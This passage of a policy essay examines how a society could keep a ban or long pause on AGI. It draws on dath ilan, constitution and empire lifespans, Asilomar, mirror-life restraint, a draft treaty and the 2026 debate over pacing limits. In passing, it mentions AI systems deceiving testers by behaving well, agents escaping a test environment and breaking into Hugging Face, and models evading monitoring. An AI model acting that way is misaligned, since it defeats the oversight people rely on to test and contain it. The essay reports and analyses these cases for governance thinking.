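Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows, especially during a war or another crisis. A constitution has no outside enforcer, but it can define a violation clearly, so that people who would be afraid to resist alone can expect others to join them. This works best if people widely know and respect the rules, and the researchers found that constitutions last longer when the public accepts the way they were adopted. An open ban on AGI could get much more of this protection than dath ilan's secret one.

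They also found that constitutions last longer if leaders can amend them easily. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs, and a ban on AGI that specified a number of chips would go out of date much faster than those articles. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved, but then they could probably raise it too. Rigid rules suit a society where technology changes slowly, which is one advantage of dath ilan's wider slowdown.

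Empires have lasted longer than constitutions. The scientist Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans fit a constant yearly risk of collapse, with an average life of about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) reports the same pattern in 168 empires over five thousand years, with an average life of 298 years. Under a constant risk, an empire that has lasted 500 years is as likely to collapse in the next year as a new one. If a ban had the same yearly risk as the empires in the larger study, 1 in 298, it would have a 51% chance of lasting 200 years.

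Marten Scheffer and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern in *The vulnerability of aging states*. Across 324 premodern states, the risk of collapse rose steeply for the first two centuries and then leveled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The constant risk in the smaller samples may also hide some aging. If some empires are sturdier than others, the weak ones tend to fall first, which should lower the average risk among the survivors. If the average stays level, individual empires may be getting weaker with age.

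These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Most empires had rivals who wanted to conquer them, and dath ilan's single government has none. A rule can also survive the government that made it. New constitutions usually keep much of the old text, and the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship wrote for Chile in 1980 outlasted the dictatorship, with many amendments. A ban on AGI might similarly survive a revolution if the new rulers understood the danger.

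On the other hand, an empire can lose a province and carry on for centuries, whereas one successful AGI project ends the restraint. Dath ilan also needs a yearly risk of failure of 1 in 6,600, which is about 22 times lower than the average empire's and 130 times lower than a fifty-year-old constitution's.

### Why one generation can't bind the next

In 1786 Thomas Paine defended Pennsylvania's right to cancel a bank's charter by arguing that no charter could be perpetual. People have "neither the power nor the right" to govern later generations, he wrote in a passage reprinted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*. He thought no public act should remain in force longer than a generation, which he put at 30 years. Thomas Jefferson gave James Madison a similar argument. In the introduction to *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins and colleagues write that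 Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire after nineteen years, a figure he took from life expectancy tables. By coincidence, the book reports that the typical constitution since then has lasted about that long.

Paine's point about power is the more serious one for AGI. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives three reasons why people so far have had little control over the distant future. They die, they can't determine their successors' values, and they can't set up institutions that will reliably pursue their goals without them. The founders of a ban can make it awkward to repeal, but their successors will control the courts, the military and the hidden base.

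Each generation has to decide again whether to keep the restraint. Two hundred years is eight generations of 25 years, and a 97% chance that all eight keep it requires a 99.6% chance for each. Dath ilan's education can pass on a great deal, including the habit of trusting the Keepers. But the Keepers also die and hand over to successors, and nobody can ever revive the Keeper who designed the policy and ask her about it.

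Dath ilan also faces the uncomfortable question of whether one generation has the right to bind later ones. Jefferson worried about people living under laws written by the dead. Those people could at least read the laws and campaign against them, while dath ilan's citizens don't know that their restriction exists.

Jefferson's solution was an expiry date, and *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. The leading country would pause AI development for a month as the technology starts to accelerate. At the end of the month, its leaders could extend the pause by another month, then by several more, for as long as necessary. A one-month pause is much easier to agree on than one lasting decades, and leaders would make each decision with the latest information.

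One commenter replied that people who want faster progress might oppose even the first month of a pause, because they would see it as likely to lead to an indefinite ban. Another pointed out that the decision-makers' motives could change during the pause, so a short pause would not guarantee a longer one.

Requiring regular renewal is also risky for a ban that has to last. If Civilization had to renew the ban every twenty years, and each vote had a 99% chance of passing, the ban would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten votes. It would be safer to keep the ban in place unless people vote to end it. They could still change their minds, though the founders would have tilted the decision toward keeping the ban.

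### AGI as the guardian of a ban on AGI

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could overcome the obstacles that stop people from binding their successors. It calls a feature of the world "locked in" if people were quite uncertain how it would turn out in the long run until something happened that ruled out most of the possibilities.

In a summary written for Forethought, MacAskill begins their argument with a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to enforce that constitution and puts it in charge of the police and the military, or makes their robots obey it. It keeps copies in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, the power can reload the original to check that their goals have stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts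 of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two countries could use similar machinery to enforce a treaty if each could verify the goals of the other's AGIs.

An AGI like this could enforce a ban on all other AGIs for a very long time. But a society has to solve alignment before it can trust an AGI to do this, and solving alignment removes the main reason for the ban. Until then, the society has to rely on people, who die, reinterpret their instructions, and sometimes change their minds.

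*AGI Ruin* reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. Yudkowsky argues that the first group with an aligned AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's GPUs. He thinks any AI weak enough to be safe without alignment would be too weak to stop the other groups. If he is right, a society can't rely on a harmless AI to police its ban.

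MacAskill lists other changes that could make a society's values last, and dath ilan has modest versions of a few. It has a single government and some influence over who is born, though it can't design its successors' preferences. Freezing people preserves their values, but they can't vote or hold office while frozen. Dath ilan hasn't reached what MacAskill calls technological maturity, the point at which a society has invented everything important and no new discovery can upset its arrangements. Slowing technology makes each year calmer but postpones that point.

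He also describes how a society could reach lasting control in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure itself for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A ban could grow stronger in the same way, but longer stages alone would not make it permanent. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage has a 5% chance of failing. The ban would have a 60% chance of surviving ten stages, or more than ten thousand years, but it would still fail eventually. If the chance of failure also halved at each stage, the ban would have a 90% chance of lasting forever. For that to happen, each generation would have to leave the next a ban that was less likely to fail, even over a period twice as long.

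The claim that AGI could keep societies stable for billions of years remains speculative. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls it one of the weakest parts of the blog's case that this century matters enormously, and describes the blog's earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". But five thousand years of fallen empires support the weaker claim that lasting control is much harder without AGI.

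### A permanent ban or a wait for alignment?

A wait has an advantage over a permanent ban because it only has to last until researchers have solved alignment. If the risk of failure is a constant 0.1% per year, a 100-year wait has about a 90% chance of succeeding, while a permanent ban is certain to fail eventually.

A condition for ending the restraint also gives people a reason to be patient. Suppose a potential builder thinks her design has a 60% chance of working, and she values success at 1, extinction at 0 and an ordinary life without AGI at 0.3. Under a permanent ban, she would rather build, since 0.6 is more than 0.3. But if she believes there is a 75% chance that waiting will bring a safe AGI that she will live to see, or be revived to see, then waiting is worth 0.825 to her. That is more than the 0.6 from building, so she has no reason to take the risk. Dath ilan can make this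 offer only to people who already know about AGI, such as those it recruits after they work out the secret.

One reader of Yudkowsky's fiction guessed that after a couple of centuries without the promised future, people would start to doubt it was coming. With a population of a billion and a lifespan of 80 years, about 2.5 billion people would be frozen after 200 years, and the living would have spent their whole lives looking after them.

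A permanent ban is simpler to enforce because every AGI project is illegal, and inspectors don't have to make an exception for the official one. The government could dismantle the hidden base, disband its staff and let their knowledge fade. A society that expects to build AGI one day has to keep the base, the staff and the knowledge, and hope that nobody misuses them in the meantime. But a permanent ban would rule out any cures or revivals that depend on AGI, so dath ilan would have to find another way to revive its dead or break its promise to them.

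How long a society should wait also depends on how reliable its restraint is. If a breach would kill everyone, the risk of one shortens the best wait, as any other background danger does. The most patient person in the earlier example would otherwise wait 145 years. A yearly failure risk of 1 in 6,600 cuts that to 112 years, and the average empire's risk of 1 in 298 cuts it to 21. At 1%, even that person should build immediately.

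People who expect the ban to fail therefore have a reason to end it early themselves, which makes their expectation partly self-fulfilling. They don't have to be reckless or selfish to think this way. Better forecasting wouldn't change their minds if the ban really were fragile.

Everyone would also have to agree on what "solved" means. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a useful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks Earth is on course for near-certain death. A society with centuries to spare should ask for much better odds. As its people tire of waiting, or grow more worried that the restraint is about to break, some will want to lower the standard.

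Nobody can check an alignment solution just by trying it. Yudkowsky writes that people could work out alignment in a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, but that the first mistake with a powerful enough system kills everyone. A lasting restraint would give dath ilan the time, but not the unlimited attempts. Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but some problems may appear only in stronger ones, such as a system learning to deceive its testers by behaving well. If the problems are ordered by how capable a system must be before they appear, and deception comes about midway, roughly half the others would first appear in systems that could already deceive.

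Reviewers could therefore approve a flawed solution, and the danger is greater if most proposals are flawed. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is sound, and the reviewers approve every sound proposal and 2% of the flawed ones. Only about a third of the approved proposals will be sound. For an approved proposal to have a 97% chance of being sound, the reviewers could approve at most about one in every 3,200 flawed proposals. If the project submitted a proposal every ten years, a 2% error rate would also add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly failure risk, which is 13 times dath ilan's entire allowance.

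It's hard to say who should do the reviewing. The project's researchers understand the work best, but they have given up ordinary lives for it and would naturally want it to succeed. The Keepers are more detached, though they share so much training that they could all miss the same flaw. Citizens chosen by lot could judge whether the reviewers were honest, but probably not whether the mathematics was right.

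Civilization could assign a separate team to find flaws in every proposal, pay it well for each one it finds, and require a ten-year delay between approval and construction. In the earlier example, the delay would reduce the value of success by 0.1% for the most patient person and by about 5% for the person who wanted to build after 10 years. That second person would presumably complain, and the others would have to outvote or compensate them when building AGI finally looked safe.

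## What has restraint on Earth relied on besides good judgment?

AI developers have never held back from AGI for long, but biologists have twice held back from work that frightened them. They did so with gene splicing in the 1970s, and they are doing so now with organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

### Seven months without certain experiments

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg talked it over with other biologists and shelved the experiment.

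Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen demonstrated a much easier way to move genes between organisms. Worried colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and Berg led the group that did. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

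In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do next. Lawyers warned them that they could be liable if their work injured somebody. Most participants agreed that research could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits.

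In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced the voluntary pause with guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their NIH grants. Officials began relaxing the guidelines a few years later, as experiments accumulated without harming anyone.

The biologists showed good judgment, but their promise was also easy to keep. The pause covered a few experiments for a few months, and they had plenty of other work to do. The people asking for it were giving up their own experiments, so others had less reason to suspect a trick. Public agencies paid for most of the research and could enforce any rules that followed.

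Researchers followed the rules less closely once they were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and started again, and nobody was hurt. Berg later warned that once companies dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of agreement.

Biologists could also begin gene splicing with nearly harmless experiments and learn from them how dangerous the rest were likely to be, which may not be possible with AGI.

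### Mirror life

The proteins in living things are made almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Its chemistry should work just as well, but immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules and might not detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it either. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

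In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support such work. This is indefinite restraint with a condition for ending it, as in dath ilan, but the scientists explained their reasons publicly, where anyone could misuse them. Some had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that research.

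The main dispute is over how early to stop. Drug designers like mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make many of them without a mirror organism. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would make longer molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose team in China builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued that mirror organisms are still remote and that research on the molecules should continue. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop, but by the end of that year governments hadn't agreed on a binding ban.

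The 2024 group expected mirror bacteria to be at least ten years away. If that was right, nobody in late 2026 has yet had to abandon a nearly finished mirror organism. Agreeing to stop at that point would be harder than agreeing not to start, and one determined scientist could still ignore everyone else, as He Jiankui did with gene editing.

### Why AI is harder to give up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has tried to work out what restraint on AI would require. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

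If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the restraint in a given year, the chance that someone breaks it that year is 0.15% in a group of 150 people, 5% in a group of 5,000 and 50% in a group of 70,000. The real risk is lower at present because nobody can build a leading AI model alone, but that depends on how much computing power building one takes.

| | Gene splicing in 1974 | Mirror life | Leading AI models |
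|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A fairly small research community | A few specialist teams, none of which could finish yet | Thousands of researchers, mostly at companies |
| What they would give up | A few months' work on certain experiments | Little so far, if work on mirror molecules continues | Large profits, medical advances and military advantages |
| How easily others could notice | Hard to see from outside, but scientists wanted to publish | Fairly easy while the work needs rare materials and skills | Easy for huge data centers, hard for small ones and for new ideas |

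AI development is easier to detect than gene splicing in one respect, because it can need its own power station. But the benefits of AI are so much larger that easier detection might not make up for the stronger incentive to continue. Asilomar is a limited comparison because Berg's colleagues weren't asking a trillion-dollar industry to stop.

### A worldwide shutdown

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Earth was never going to take dath ilan's route, but in March 2023 he called for much of it in *Time* magazine. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on training as algorithms improved. They would also be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an air strike, even if this raised the risk of nuclear war.

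An open letter that month had asked AI labs for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little, and the leading labs didn't pause. He and Nate Soares repeated the call for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he thinks only a shutdown would work, he has reason to ask for one even if he expects a refusal, so his calls for one needn't mean that he had become more hopeful about Earth.

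Scher and colleagues turn the demand into treaty language. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, and to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Very little of their plan relies on voluntary compliance, though they cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research bans voluntarily.

The proposed treaty first limits training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. A developer may not use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, slightly less than some leading models of mid-2025 needed. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods from an approved list. Training runs below 10^22 need no permission. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10^23, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.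 People may keep using today's AI, and the treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit the number of computing operations instead, because inspectors can count them.

To make the counting possible, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the owners had described it honestly. Other inspectors would watch chip factories and follow new chips to their destinations.

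Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem because, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 chips would pass the upper limit in 12 days. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips, but they aren't sure about one with 1,000.

That might not be disastrous at first, because the limit is deliberately low. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach a hundred times the limit. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, that hundredfold margin would disappear in a little over four years.

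They therefore want to restrict research as well. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, or better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident, so a researcher on Earth would have something like a Keeper to turn to.

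Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for dath ilan's habit of hiring people who have dangerous knowledge. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments set up a center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

Governments would first respond to treaty violators with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. If these failed, they could take stronger action to disrupt the project. The treaty has to work better than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived several new nuclear powers under that treaty, but a single superintelligence could be enough to kill everyone.

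The ban would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest that an internationally monitored project do the building.

### The treaty beside dath ilan

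The draft and dath ilan both combine limits on computing with limits on research, but they assume very different societies:

| | Dath ilan | The 2025 draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One world government, in secret | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Computers | Slow progress, and powerful machines only in a hidden base in one version | Existing AI keeps running, and inspectors watch large clusters |
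| Dangerous research | Most people never learn that AGI is an option | Everyone knows, and certain topics are illegal |
| Finding violators | Pervasive electronic surveillance | Inspections, spying, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Preparing for safe AI | A huge secret project | Alignment research, then a monitored international project |

Dath ilan's leaders could rely on citizens to trust them without an explanation. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China will each think the other is hiding chips. The inspectors they propose would substitute for trust, and would do so fairly well for large data centers.

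Surprise inspections are less useful against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. These two are initially the only members of the council in charge, which can order a surprise inspection only if both agree, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. They would also run intelligence operations against each other, and could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating. But spies can't always confirm or rule out cheating, and a mistaken accusation could end the treaty.

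The plan also depends on the lucky fact that few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. If any competent workshop could make AI chips, inspectors would have far more places to watch. Dath ilan's government, though, could have prevented such workshops from spreading.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan was technically good enough if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that AI progress could undermine it. They concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. That assumption has since weakened. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that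 AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Inspectors would now also need to know what people were using existing models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check.

### What should a limit measure?

Some AI developers now want limits too, though much looser ones. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused part of its development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

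On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

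This would be a series of short waits, each with its own condition for ending, whereas dath ilan has one long wait. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. They did suggest measuring progress using Pachocki's idea of perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token (a small piece of text) that actually comes next. The model's loss is the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

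Developers take this measurement after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict large amounts of text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

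A limit on loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

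Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model's perplexity would be infinite, because it would give some real words a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could make a model give one token in a hundred a thousandth of the probability it otherwise would, which would raise its perplexity by about 7%.

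Kaplan's third worry is that if only pretraining had a limit, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

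Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki had already raised, including progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing labs. Pachocki and Kaplan both want common limits and agree on much of the evidence, but they disagree about how far to rely on one number.

The choice of what to limit also favors some labs over others. A lab that is especially good at reinforcement learning would do well under a limit on pretraining, while a lab that is behind in it would prefer a limit on finished models, and each could argue honestly for the limit that suited it.

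Dath ilan's schools teach children about Goodhart's curse, so its people would expect a measure to become less reliable once labs had a reason to manipulate it. They would probably change the measure sooner and hire better auditors than Earth would. But they would still need an observable number that tracks danger, and perhaps nobody knows of a good one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would weigh how much model development AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it, as heavily as the usual measures of performance.

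An imperfect limit may still be worth having. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple cap on pretraining if a reasonable third party judges compliance, since labs could improve the standard as they found its faults. Their main concern is that labs would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the cap ended or somebody broke it, capabilities could then jump towards the level they would have reached without it. They think the time gained could outweigh this danger, but they would much prefer a cap that also slowed algorithmic progress.

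### A developer that would prefer a wiser civilization

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company writes there that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more careful attention to whether AI systems matter morally. Anthropic calls its own strategy a bet that it is better to take part in AI development and try to influence it than to abstain.

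This implies that Anthropic thinks the present race is a poor way to build AGI. But Anthropic doesn't claim that a wiser civilization would refuse to build it, so it isn't endorsing dath ilan's policy.

Anthropic can consistently say that it would be better if everyone slowed down while staying in the race itself. If the risk of catastrophe were 20% with Anthropic in the race, 22% without it and 5% if everyone slowed down, Anthropic should stay and still wish that everyone would slow down. But if its presence makes rivals hurry, so that leaving would cut the risk to 18%, it should leave. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and a company that makes money by staying is poorly placed to judge which is safer.

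Other developers can use the same reasoning. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If five companies each think this, all five will build, and each may be right that quitting alone would achieve little. This is the coordination failure that dath ilan's training and world government are meant to prevent.

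A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports rules that would bind it along with everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed several, including outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI's leaders have called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

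The companies give up something under these proposals only if governments act on them. Meanwhile, Lehane writes that OpenAI aims to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision, but won't pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless that can be done safely. OpenAI says its pause in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is some evidence of restraint, but also of how much ground a company can lose by holding back alone.

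### The case against a halt

Many people who take the dangers seriously still oppose a halt. They can point to the benefits, which are much larger than anything the biologists at Asilomar put off. OpenAI argues in its essay that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments, and strengthening defenses against cyberattacks. Brockman has described a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders fix important systems before similar tools reach most attackers. A badly timed halt might waste some of that period.

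The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep today's AI and give up only future improvements. They also doubt that defenders can always keep up, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. But a person who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a thousand could agree with all of that and still think the treaty gives up far too much.

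A second objection is that researchers may need stronger AI to learn how to align it. Lehane wants to use each generation of models to make the next one safer. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs might be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones might already be too dangerous to trust. They concede that the plan might work if labs were much more careful than they are now, but they object to staking everyone's life on it.

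Opponents also fear the powers a halt would give governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse a system that centralizes AI chips and tracks researchers, but they consider the present course worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This answer is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years or never would see too little benefit in the treaty to justify tracking researchers for fifty years.

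A halt might also fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next rival might need a couple of years to catch up. The researchers conclude that a ban has to be worldwide. A skeptic can use the same figures to argue that any ban governments are likely to agree on would only shift the lead to less careful developers.

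Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty and suggest building up to it in stages. They also write that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's hidden project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Both supporters and opponents of a halt could cite that scenario in their favor.

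None of these cases involves a society as competent as dath ilan. Four of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter had won or would later win Nobel Prizes, but the signers still depended on Earth's funding agencies, courts and universities. They also faced an easier problem than AGI, so we can't tell how much of their success was due to their wisdom. The AI companies' failure to stop is just as hard to interpret, because they have neither dath ilan's education nor a government that could make their rivals stop too.
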